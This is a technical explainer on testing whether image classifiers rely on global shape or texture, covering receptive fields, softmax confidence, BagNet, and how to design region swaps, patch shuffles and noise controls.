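# Region swaps and Gaussian noise as tests of whether image classifiers rely on global shape

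## What image classifiers compute, and what shape, texture and confidence mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list, such as "zebra" or "school bus", usually with a probability for every label on the list. Modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of numerical weights until it labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Nobody writes down rules for telling a zebra from a horse, so people may not know whether even a very accurate classifier recognizes a zebra by its stripes, its hooves, or the way its legs, body, neck and head fit together.

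Two simple tests can help show whether a classifier relies on an animal's overall shape or the texture of its coat. The first rearranges the picture, for instance by exchanging opposite quadrants (a region swap), which breaks up the animal's shape but keeps its coat texture. The second adds random noise to every pixel, which obscures the coat's fine detail but leaves the coarse outline. The classifier's remaining accuracy and confidence are evidence of which cue it relies on. Interpreting that evidence requires some knowledge of how a classifier turns pixels into a label.

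### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, is one of the most heavily studied image classifiers. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. A 224×224-pixel photograph of a zebra enters the network as a grid of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue.

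The first layer has 64 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 7×7 pixels. The layer places a filter over one corner of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a vertical edge from dark to light. The layer then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture. This operation, called convolution, uses the same weights at every position, so an edge at the top left gets the same response as an identical edge at the bottom right. The layer outputs 64 maps of 112×112 numbers. Each map shows where one pattern occurs and how strongly.

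A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood and shrinks the maps to 56×56. Each later layer applies its filters to the previous layer's maps instead of to pixels, so it responds to combinations of the patterns that layer detected. Over these layers, the maps shrink to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7.

Each number in a map (a "unit") depends on some area of the original picture, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width r for a simple stack of layers:

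r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)

Here k_l is the width of the filter in layer l, and s_l is its stride, the number of positions it moves at a time. In ResNet-50, the receptive field is 7 pixels wide after the first layer, 11 after the pooling step and 19 after the next 3×3 filter. By the last layer it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture. The receptive fields of older networks were slightly narrower than the picture, at 195 pixels for AlexNet and 212 for VGG-16.

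So every unit in the last layer of ResNet-50 could in principle depend on the whole zebra. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the unit far more than pixels at the rim, because they can reach it by many more paths through the layers. In their analysis, influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. The theoretical field widens in proportion to the number of layers, but the area with substantial influence widens only with the square root of that number. Training enlarges that area somewhat. A receptive field of 483 pixels therefore shows only that a network can combine the head with the hindquarters.

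ResNet-50 then averages each 7×7 map down to a single number, which matters for region swaps because the average doesn't record where in the map a response occurred. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step, which it says "sums out the spatial information". If a map holds a response of 4.9 in one cell and zero in the other 48, its average is 0.1 whichever cell it was. The last layer receives a list of how strongly each pattern occurred, without the positions, and computes from it one weighted sum per class. The arrangement of parts can still affect the answer, but only if earlier layers have built it into the patterns themselves, for instance with a unit that responds to a head above forelegs. The design allows training to produce such units but doesn't require it.

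### From scores to confidence

The 1,000 sums are class scores, or logits, and they can be any numbers at all. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Suppose there are only three classes.

| Scores (zebra, horse, tiger) | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
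| 2, 0, −2 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| 5, 4, 3 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |

Confidence, the probability of the top answer, depends only on the gaps between scores. In the second row, every score is three lower but the probabilities are the same, an invariance that *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) also notes. In the third row, the zebra score is still 5, but competing scores are higher, so confidence is 20 points lower. If noise lowered the score of every class by the same amount, confidence would not change.

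The difference between two classes' scores can also be calculated from their probabilities, as the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) gives a ResNet-50's output for an ordinary photograph of a cat: 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat. The tabby's score was therefore about 1.4 higher than the fox's and 3.1 higher than the Siamese's.

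Confidence in a class depends on the gaps between its score and the scores of all the other classes, including those far down the list. If the zebra score is 5 higher than each of two other scores, confidence in zebra is 98.7%. With 999 other classes and the same gap to each, it is 12.9%. Confidence figures from a ten-class problem and a thousand-class problem are therefore not directly comparable.

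The margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, determines how far the scores must move before the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove that a perturbation can flip the label only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of score changes. In the first row of the table the margin is 2. Lowering zebra by 1 and raising horse by 1 produces a tie. That change has length √2, and √2 times √2 is 2, so the bound is exact here. A picture with a wide margin can be heavily damaged before accuracy changes, though confidence may already be falling. The label can also change while top-class confidence stays the same, as when the answer goes from zebra at 87% to horse at 87%, which is a reason to record the probability of the original class as well.

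A confidence of 87% means "right 87 times out of 100" only if the classifier is calibrated, and softmax does not ensure that. Its exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure Gaussian noise to a classifier for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Its average confidence was 91%, although the input contained no digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, their network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. Right answers still tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones, so confidence is useful for ranking pictures by how likely the classifier is to be right, even where the percentage itself is misleading.

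### Transformers and vision-language models

The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), is an alternative to the convolutional network. It cuts the picture into patches, commonly of 16×16 pixels, which makes 196 patches for a 224×224 picture. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a vector marking the patch's position, and passes the results through layers of self-attention, each of which updates every patch's vector with a weighted mix of all the others. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that the receptive field is the whole picture after the first such layer. The 256 pixels inside a 16×16 patch still always enter together. Unlike a convolutional network, which has neighbourhood built into every layer, a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its training data.

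Vision-language models let users specify the classes when they use the model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP, a pair of encoders for images and text, on 400 million image-text pairs so that matching pairs receive similar vectors. To classify a picture, the user types in the class names, and the similarity between the picture and each name, times a learned scale factor, is the score for the softmax. Confidence therefore depends partly on which names the user typed. Chat-style models reply in words. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave such models a lettered list of classes and asked for one letter. Some replied with a whole sentence, and the researchers counted a reply as wrong if they could not recover a choice from it. They could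 also shift the balance between shape and texture answers by rewording the prompt, which is impossible with a fixed-class classifier because it takes no prompt.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

A zebra's texture is its striped coat, repeated surface detail that identifies the animal from a small area, wherever that area lies in the picture. Local shape consists of contours that are visible within a small area but not repeated across it, such as the curve of an ear or the corner where hoof meets leg. Global shape is the arrangement of parts and outline across the whole animal, with four legs under a rounded body and a neck rising at one end. A region swap leaves texture and local shape mostly intact but destroys global shape.

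A classifier can assign a class with high confidence from texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues showed their ResNet-50 an image of only elephant skin, and it classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence, higher than its confidence in "tabby cat" for an image of a whole cat.

The borders between global shape, local shape and texture are a matter of convention. Seen from very close, a zebra's stripe is a single edge between black and white, which is local shape. From a few metres away, the stripes are texture. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, calls texture "shape at a fine scale". Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and accept that this makes one bottle an object but many bottles side by side a texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025),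 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and object that the texture images used by Geirhos and colleagues also contained contours and pieces of silhouette.

In practice, experimenters separate global from local shape by choosing a scale. Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the cells to suppress global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to suppress local shape. On a 224-pixel picture, those cells are about 75 and 37 pixels wide. A zebra's ear that fits inside a 37-pixel cell when the animal is far away will not fit when its head fills the frame, so the same grid removes different things from different photographs. Some of the long dispute over whether convolutional networks favour texture stems from differences in the scales researchers choose and how strongly they suppress each cue.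 *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) recently reopened that dispute in favour of texture.

### Why accuracy does not reveal the cue

Ordinary test scores may not show which feature a classifier relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task, telling moons from stars. The moons are smaller, and in both the training and the test pictures, moons and stars tend to appear in different places. A classifier can therefore pass the test by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. A simple network trained on these pictures learned location. Exposing a rule that counts pixels requires pictures that break the link between size and class, such as moons and stars of random size.

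Classifiers can also label real photographs fairly accurately without using global shape. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are too small to relate distant parts of a picture. Geirhos and colleagues report that with a window of 9×9 pixels, less than 0.2% of the picture, the network's top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of ImageNet validation pictures. With 33×33 pixels the figure was 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted ResNet-50. This does not mean that ResNet-50 works like a BagNet, but a top-five accuracy of about 86% is not evidence that a classifier uses global shape.

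Classifiers therefore need stress tests, which evaluate them on pictures altered to probe one particular kind of reliance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models that differ only in their random training seed, and perform equally well on ordinary tests, can perform differently on stress tests. This is a good reason to run stress tests and to avoid treating one trained copy as representative of its architecture.

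Region swaps and Gaussian noise test a classifier with changes that are either fixed in advance or random, and that don't depend on the classifier. An adversarial attack instead uses the classifier's gradients, which give the most harmful direction of change for each pixel, to search for the worst small alteration. If scores respond roughly linearly to small changes, a random change to 150,528 pixel values typically moves a score about 1/388 as far as a change of equal size in the worst direction (388 is the square root of 150,528). Noise therefore tests the average case, and a classifier can do well on it and still fail under attack.

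The two also affect confidence differently. Kalita and Singh attacked classifiers using a standard gradient method with a very small budget, 2/255, and tested whether low confidence could identify the attacked pictures. It scored 0.37 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so the attacked pictures tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones.

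## Deciding in advance what result would show reliance on shape

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of a set of photographs correctly, but only 70% after a tester swaps opposite quadrants in each one. People who thought it used global shape can cite the 20-point drop, while those who thought it used texture can cite the remaining 70% accuracy. The result can count against one side only if both sides said beforehand what they expected.

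Geirhos and colleagues tested two competing hypotheses, that networks recognise objects by shape and that they recognise them by texture. Region swaps require a third, that networks recognise objects by local shape, because a swap that destroys global shape leaves most local shape intact. Three hypothetical classifiers, each using a single cue, illustrate these hypotheses. A texture counter adds up how much of the picture looks like striped coat, fur or grass, wherever it lies. A part detector responds to contours such as a zebra's ear or hoof, wherever they lie. A layout matcher requires legs under a body with a neck at one end, whatever the coat looks like.

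In the table, "holds" means relative accuracy (accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals) stays near 1, and "falls" means accuracy drops towards chance. "Tie" marks the cells where two classifiers predict the same thing.

| | Coarse swap: opposite quadrants | Fine shuffle: cells smaller than parts | Weak noise: hides surface detail | Heavy noise: leaves only the outline |
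|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture counter | holds (tie) | holds | falls | falls (tie) |
| Part detector | holds (tie) | falls (tie) | holds (tie) | falls (tie) |
| Layout matcher | falls | falls (tie) | holds (tie) | holds |

A coarse swap cuts through very little of the animal's coat and few of its parts. A fine shuffle cuts up the ears and hooves, but a small cell can still contain a few stripes. Noise has the opposite effect and obscures the coarse outline last. Its values at different pixels are independent, so they partly cancel along a long contour but much less across a stripe a few pixels wide.

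Every column has a tie, so no single test separates all three classifiers. For example, a classifier that keeps its accuracy after a coarse swap could be a texture counter or a part detector. The two rearrangements together separate all three, and so do the two noise levels. Running all four tests therefore gives two answers, from two kinds of damage with different side effects. If the answers agree, a side effect is less likely to explain the result.

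Real classifiers mix cues, so two more patterns are worth writing down in advance. A classifier that can manage with either texture or outline will stay accurate in all four columns. One whose accuracy falls in all four may need every cue at once, or it may fail on any picture unlike its training data, and we cannot tell which from these four tests.

### BagNet, a classifier that provably ignores layout

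The prediction that a classifier without access to layout will survive a coarse swap can be made exact. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced many of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that no unit in the last layer depends on more than a q×q window of the picture. They built versions with q = 9, 17 and 33. BagNet turns each window into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns those into one score per class. The picture's score for class c is the average over all N windows:

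z_c(x) = (1/N) Σ_p e_c(x_p)

Here x_p is the window at position p, and e_c(x_p) is the score for class c computed from this window alone. The function e_c is the same at every position and receives no information about p.

Now cut the picture x into equal cells along a grid and rearrange the cells to make a new picture, Tx. Some windows lie entirely inside one cell. They travel with the cell, their pixels don't change, and so they contribute the same scores as before. When one average is subtracted from the other, all those terms cancel. Only the m windows that cross a cut line remain:

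z_c(Tx) − z_c(x) = (1/N) [ Σ_crossing e_c((Tx)_p) − Σ_crossing e_c(x_p) ]

Each sum has m terms. If R_c is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that any window in either picture gives to class c, then each pair of terms differs by at most R_c, and

|z_c(Tx) − z_c(x)| ≤ (m/N) · R_c

The proof assumes that cells move by a whole number of window steps. BagNet-17 meets this condition in a quadrant swap, since its windows start 8 pixels apart and each quadrant moves by 112 pixels, or 14 steps. Of its 676 windows, 100 cross a seam, so no class score can change by more than about 15% of R_c. A finer grid raises m, and once the cells are narrower than the windows, every window crosses a seam and the bound is useless.

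That bound is a worst case. *PatchGuard* (2020), which uses BagNet to defend classifiers against adversarial patches, gives some evidence about the typical case. BagNet-17 labelled 95.9% of pictures correctly on ImageNette, a ten-class version of ImageNet. Deleting the scores from a block of 8×8 windows, about 9% of the total, reduced accuracy to 95.7%, averaged over all positions of the block. Seams are somewhat worse than deletions, because a window that crosses a seam still contributes a score, based on whatever the join resembles.

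BagNet models both the texture counter and the part detector, since a 33-pixel window can contain an eye or a beak. Brendel and Bethge examined the highest-scoring windows for each class and found that BagNet identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on them. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench held up as a trophy. None of these identifications depends on how the parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

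### How closely standard networks resembled BagNet

BagNet did better on ImageNet than many researchers expected. Brendel and Bethge reported the top-five accuracies in the table below for windows of 17 and 33 pixels (the 33-pixel figure is slightly higher than the one given earlier). Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) reported BagNet's top-one accuracies in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They also found that BagNets were near chance at telling apart pictures made of the same pieces in different arrangements. ResNet-50's top-one accuracy is from *PatchGuard*.

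| Network | Widest area behind one unit | Top-one accuracy | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 55.1% | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 61.3% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 76.1% | 92.9% |

With 17-pixel windows, BagNet matched AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. With 33-pixel windows, it was about 5 points behind ResNet-50 on top-five accuracy but 15 points behind on top-one. Local evidence is apparently better for narrowing the options to a few classes than for identifying the correct one among them. The gap doesn't show that ResNet-50 uses global shape, because a wider receptive field also lets a network use larger parts.

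Brendel and Bethge also compared BagNet with the standard networks of the time. They found a correlation of 0.88 between the class scores of BagNet-33 and those of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, but treated it as only a first hint that the two behave similarly. They then used an algorithm that scrambles a picture into a texture while roughly preserving the local features VGG-16 responds to. People find many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy on them fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

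Brendel and Bethge used masking to test whether distant parts of a picture interact. They divided each picture into squares and painted over every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one square at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the score changes from masking the squares separately must add up to the change from masking them together, provided the squares are more than a window apart. The same was almost true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks the changes added up less closely, so the effect of one part depended more on the rest of the picture.

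Masking the 100 small squares that BagNet-17 weighted most heavily, about an eighth of the picture in total, lowered the average probability of the leading class to 15% for VGG-16, 26% for ResNet-50 and 37% for ResNet-152. Masking BagNet's squares lowered these probabilities more than masking squares chosen by several standard methods that had full access to the network being tested.

In 2019 this was good evidence that VGG-16 was close to a bag of local features, but weaker evidence that ResNets were. The scrambling algorithm did not work on ResNets, for reasons nobody fully understood, and both masking experiments suggested that deeper networks used larger spatial relationships. All of these networks are also convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the comparison provides little evidence about later transformers.

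### Sufficiency and reliance

A cue is sufficient if a classifier can get the right answer from it alone. A classifier relies on a cue if removing only that cue lowers its accuracy. Neither implies the other, though people often confuse them. A coarse region swap tests reliance on global shape because it removes the layout and keeps everything else. Heavy noise removes most other cues but keeps the outline, so it tests whether global shape is sufficient.

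A classifier may have learned global shape and still give the same label after a region swap, because its other cues are enough. Suppose the classes are zebra and horse, and the score for zebra is 5 higher, with stripes contributing 3 and layout 2. If a swap removes the contribution from layout, zebra still leads by 3, so the label doesn't change. Confidence drops only from 99.3% to 95.3%, even though layout supplied two fifths of the lead. An unchanged label therefore shows that layout wasn't necessary for classifying those pictures, but it isn't evidence that the network failed to learn layout.

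Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly, as the relative accuracy that remains after suppressing one cue. They also suppressed two of the three cues they studied (shape, texture and colour) at once, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. Accuracy was highest when only shape was left, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether the models' internal representations distinguish an object from its background. For several models, randomising the textures did not reduce how accurately a probe could detect that distinction. The paper concludes that shape is sufficient for the task, but says explicitly that the models might still use texture at other times. A classifier could also use shape to separate an animal from its background and then use the texture of its coat to identify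 it.

A failure on swapped images is also ambiguous. The cut may have gone through an ear or eye that the classifier needed, in which case the failure reflects reliance on local shape. Swapping also creates straight, high-contrast edges that rarely occur in photographs, and Burgert and colleagues caution that such block-like artefacts can affect a model regardless of which cue the test targets. Conversely, they note that a network trained with Cutout, which blanks out random squares of an image, may tolerate shuffled patches partly because they resemble its training pictures.

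A network can also fail a swap because it relies on location. In the earlier toy task of telling stars from moons, the network learned where each object tends to appear. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Exchanging the left and right halves of the picture would move an intact star from the top right to the top left, where the network would label it a moon. Its accuracy would collapse even though it ignores shape. Exchanging diagonally opposite quadrants would move the star to the other star position, and the network would pass. Either swap alone would mislead a tester.

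So the prediction written down in advance should compare two drops in accuracy. If the classifier relies on global shape, accuracy should fall further after a coarse swap than after a control that adds similar seams and cuts through similar parts but leaves the layout unchanged.

### Shuffling feature maps inside the network

Shuffling the network's feature maps instead of rearranging the picture also avoids the problem of seams. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the values in each feature map before passing them to the next layer, using a different order for each map and new orders on every pass. This preserved information about how strongly each pattern occurred, but removed information about where.

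They trained VGG-16 this way on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in 100 classes, and kept shuffling during the test. The receptive fields below follow from the formula in the previous section.

| Layers shuffled, counting from the last | Receptive field of the first units shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 74.10% |
| 31% | 76 pixels | 74.07% |
| 54% | 32 pixels | 71.44% |
| 77% | 10 pixels | 57.05% |

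Fan and colleagues conclude that spatial information in later layers isn't necessary for good accuracy, and their results support this. The results don't show that global shape is unnecessary, however. With 54% of the layers shuffled, the units that lose their positions can already depend on all 32 pixels of the picture's width, so earlier layers may have built the layout into the patterns before the shuffling starts. When the shuffled units cover only 10 pixels, accuracy is 17 points lower. When they shuffled the pixels of the input picture, VGG-16 still got 16% right, presumably from colour, compared with 1% for guessing.

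The ImageNet results have the same limitation. Shuffling the last 6% of ResNet-50's layers reduced its accuracy from 75.5% to 74.7%, and shuffling the last 8% of VGG-16's layers raised its accuracy slightly, from 73.0% to 73.5%. In VGG-16, the shuffled units already had receptive fields 164 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide.

An experiment on object detection confirmed that the shuffling removed information about position. A detector has to name each object and draw a box around it. Shuffling the last layer of the detector's main network doubled the share of boxes with the right class but the wrong place, from 14.2% to 28.4%. The share with the right class hardly changed (73.3% before, 73.7% after).

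The most useful result for planning a swap test came from a network trained without shuffling. Shuffling the positions within each feature map in roughly the last 30% of its layers, only at test time, cut its accuracy from 74.10% to 23.49%. A network trained with the same shuffling reached 74.07%, so the task clearly did not require the lost information, even though the drop looks like heavy reliance on layout. Part of the drop may have had a different cause. Each map was shuffled in its own random order, so responses to the same spot in the picture no longer lined up, and later layers received combinations that had not occurred in training.

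Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained networks with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide, froze them, and trained a second network on top that could combine features from across the picture. When they scrambled the features, they moved each location's whole set as a unit, which changes the arrangement of the parts without cutting any of them.

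On line drawings, which have no texture, the second network greatly improved the frozen networks with small receptive fields. Training it on features in a fixed scrambled order removed much of that benefit. On photographs of animals, the improvement was small even without scrambling. Scrambling only at test time had a weak effect on the animals and a very strong one on the drawings. Farahat and colleagues also scrambled features among neighbouring locations only, which did much less harm, so the large losses came from the broken arrangement and not from scrambling itself. Even on the drawings, widening the frozen network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels helped little. They concluded that convolutional networks use arrangement to build medium-sized features, and found no evidence that they use the shape of the whole object.

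Reliance also varied widely between ImageNet classes. For the network with 11-pixel receptive fields, some classes kept 91% of their F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, after scrambling, while others kept only 5%. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most affected. Two testers would probably disagree about whether the network ignores arrangement if one used only zebras and the other only horse carts. Testers therefore have to choose the classes in advance, along with the predictions, and it makes sense to predict a smaller drop for zebras than for horse carts.

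## Building a region swap and its controls

A region swap takes only a few lines of code, but the meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on how large the regions are and where they go. Testers also need to compare the result with a control that has similar seams.

### Swapping, shuffling and rotating

The pseudocode below rearranges a square picture x that is n pixels wide.

```
swap_quadrants(x):
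    y = copy of x
    y[top left],  y[bottom right] = x[bottom right], x[top left]
    y[top right], y[bottom left]  = x[bottom left],  x[top right]
    return y

shuffle_patches(x, k):              # n must be a multiple of k
    cells = cut x into k×k squares of side n/k
    order = random order of the k² cells
    return the cells, laid out in that order

rotate_patches(x, k):
    cells = cut x into k×k squares of side n/k
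    turn each cell by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, at random
    return the cells, each in its old place
```

Swapping both diagonal pairs of quadrants is the same as shifting the whole picture sideways by half its width and down by half its height, with whatever leaves one side wrapping around to the opposite side. This cuts the picture through its centre and joins its old outer edges in the middle.

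The rotation rule comes from *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). One of the four angles is 0 degrees, so about a quarter of the cells don't turn.

Burgert and colleagues used both shuffling and rotation to suppress shape, and measured the effect on 800 photographs with a 6×6 grid. Their shape score compares the edges in the altered picture with those in the original, and 1 means no change. It was 0.176 after shuffling and 0.293 after rotation, while their texture score stayed at 1.000 for both. The shape score is an imperfect measure of shape because it compares edges at the same position, so moving an intact zebra ten pixels to the left would also lower it. The texture score is capped at 1, so it does not reflect any extra fine detail that the seams add.

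Rotation is a milder change than shuffling by the shape score, but it can lower a network's accuracy more. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) reports tests of a ResNet-34 that classified 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. With a 4×4 grid, its accuracy was 53.8% after shuffling and 46.5% after rotation. Rotation leaves the head at the front and the legs underneath, but it turns many of these parts on their side, and filters trained on upright pictures may not respond to a sideways ear. Rotation is therefore useful as a second test of shape in general, but it doesn't test global shape well.

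The rearrangement should come after resizing and cropping. Testers commonly scale an ImageNet picture to 256 pixels and keep the central 224. If they shuffled first, the crop would remove 16 pixels from the outer side of every cell at the edge, making the cells unequal in size. The altered pictures should also not be stored as JPEGs, because JPEG adds artefacts around sharp edges. Kihara and colleagues saved their edge maps and silhouettes as PNG files for this reason.

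### How large the cells should be

A coarse grid is meant to break global shape and spare everything smaller. Simple counting shows how far it does so. Take a square window r pixels wide, about the size of some local feature, and a cell p pixels wide. Along one axis, the window can start at any of p positions in the cell, and it fits inside the cell from p − r + 1 of them. The same holds along the other axis, so the share of windows that no cut crosses is

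((p − r + 1) / p)²

If the window is wider than the cell, the share is zero. For a 224-pixel picture and the two larger BagNet window sizes, the results are:

| Grid | Cell width p | 17-pixel windows left intact | 33-pixel windows left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 112 | 73% | 51% |
| 4×4 | 56 | 51% | 18% |
| 8×8 | 28 | 18% | 0% |

The formula counts the picture's outer border as a cut, so it slightly underestimates the share of windows that cross no seam. Counting only windows that lie entirely inside the picture gives (k(p − r + 1) / (n − r + 1))². For a 2×2 grid and 17-pixel windows, this is 85%, which matches the 576 of BagNet-17's 676 windows that cross no seam. For an 8×8 grid, it is only 21% for 17-pixel windows and zero for 33-pixel windows.

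An 8×8 shuffle therefore destroys most local features as well as the layout, so a network that fails on it may be relying on either. By the first formula, even the 3×3 grid that Burgert and colleagues used to suppress global shape leaves only about a third of 33-pixel windows intact.

This is a reason to use a 2×2 grid, but a quadrant that large can contain a zebra's whole head, neck and one foreleg in the right arrangement. A network that passes the 2×2 test may be using that partial layout. It therefore makes sense to run several grids and report the share of intact windows next to each accuracy.

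The grid also has to fit the picture. A 224-pixel picture divides evenly by 2, 4, 7 and 8, but not by 3 or 6. One option, mentioned in a code comment in the open-source image library Kornia, is to drop the leftover pixels and resize the result. But resizing recalculates every pixel, which slightly blurs fine texture. Cropping the original and the shuffled picture to the same size, a multiple of k, avoids this blurring.

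Vision transformers impose a further constraint because they also cut the picture into patches. Qin and colleagues made their cells a multiple of the transformer's patch size, so that no patch mixed pixels from two cells. They point out that shuffling single patches is then equivalent to shuffling the position vectors. Each patch reaches the network unchanged but with the wrong position vector. A 224-pixel picture has 14 patches of 16 pixels on each side, so 2×2 and 7×7 grids meet this condition. In a 4×4 grid each cell is 3.5 patches wide, so two of the three cuts in each direction run through the middle of patches. At 384 pixels, the size Qin and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the picture has 24 patches on each side, and grids of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 cells per side all fit.

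### Fixed or random order

A random shuffle of a k×k grid leaves one cell in place on average, whatever the size of the grid, because each of the k² cells has a 1 in k² chance of landing where it started. That cell covers 1/64 of the image in an 8×8 grid and a quarter of it in a 2×2 grid.

Four quadrants can be arranged in only 24 orders, of which one is the original picture and only nine move every quadrant. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the originals right and 66% of the pictures that really change. If the shuffle leaves one picture in 24 unchanged, the tester will measure 67%. That error is small, but it always makes the classifier look less dependent on layout. Kornia's jigsaw function excludes the unchanged order by default, although single cells can still stay where they are. By default, it also shuffles each picture with a probability of only 0.5. A tester who overlooked this would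 measure about 78% in the same example.

A fixed swap avoids these problems. It makes the same change to every picture, needs no random seed to reproduce, and gives two classifiers the same test. But it also moves everything at the top left to the same new place, which can mislead a tester if the network relies on location, as with the stars and moons. Random orders average over such effects. With quadrants, the tester can get both advantages by running all nine orders that move every quadrant. With finer grids, it is enough to draw several random orders per picture, save the seeds, and give every classifier the same orders.

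The order matters much more if the network also trains on the rearranged pictures. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, moved the pixels of every training and test picture into one fixed random order. A convolutional network trained from scratch on these pictures still got 98.2% of MNIST digits right, compared with 99.5% on normal digits. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 57.3%. The network can partly learn a fixed order because each original pixel always moves to the same place.

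Networks can also adapt to shuffled patches. Qin and colleagues trained a vision transformer entirely on pictures with shuffled patches, and it classified 79.1% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, only 5 percentage points fewer than one trained normally. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), ResNet-50s learned to tell which image generator had made a picture. When trained and tested on shuffled patches, they were right 99.4% of the time with 32-pixel patches and 92.5% with 8-pixel patches. These experiments show that the patches contain enough information for the task. Testing whether a network relies on global shape requires rearranging only the test pictures, without retraining the network.

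### Where the object is

If a zebra stands entirely within the top left quadrant, a quadrant swap moves it to the bottom right with its global shape intact, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the network needs global shape. This is common with small objects. An object a quarter as wide and as high as the picture, placed at random, lies clear of both cuts about 45% of the time.

If each photograph is cropped so that the object is centred and fills most of the frame, the cuts will go through the object. Cropping also enlarges the object and removes background, so the unswapped pictures need the same crop. But the cuts then always go through the middle of the object, which in a close-up of a dog's face is the nose. Moving the cuts by a few pixels from picture to picture spreads the damage over different parts.

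A centred object also allows a check on the background, which a region swap leaves largely intact. Qin and colleagues replaced the patches in the centre of the picture with patches from its margins. At their rate of 0.25, the replaced area in a 384-pixel picture is a square of 12×12 patches. If a network still classifies the picture as a zebra, it may be relying on the savannah or on parts of the animal outside the square. Either way, its success on the region-swapped picture is weak evidence about how it processes the animal.

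### Mixing pixels as well as moving regions

Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, built a wider set of seven transformations and tested them on networks and people. The transformations vary the size of the regions, the probability that a pixel changes places, and whether whole regions move. Some regions are square blocks, and others are superpixels, which are irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixels follow the outlines in the picture better than squares do.

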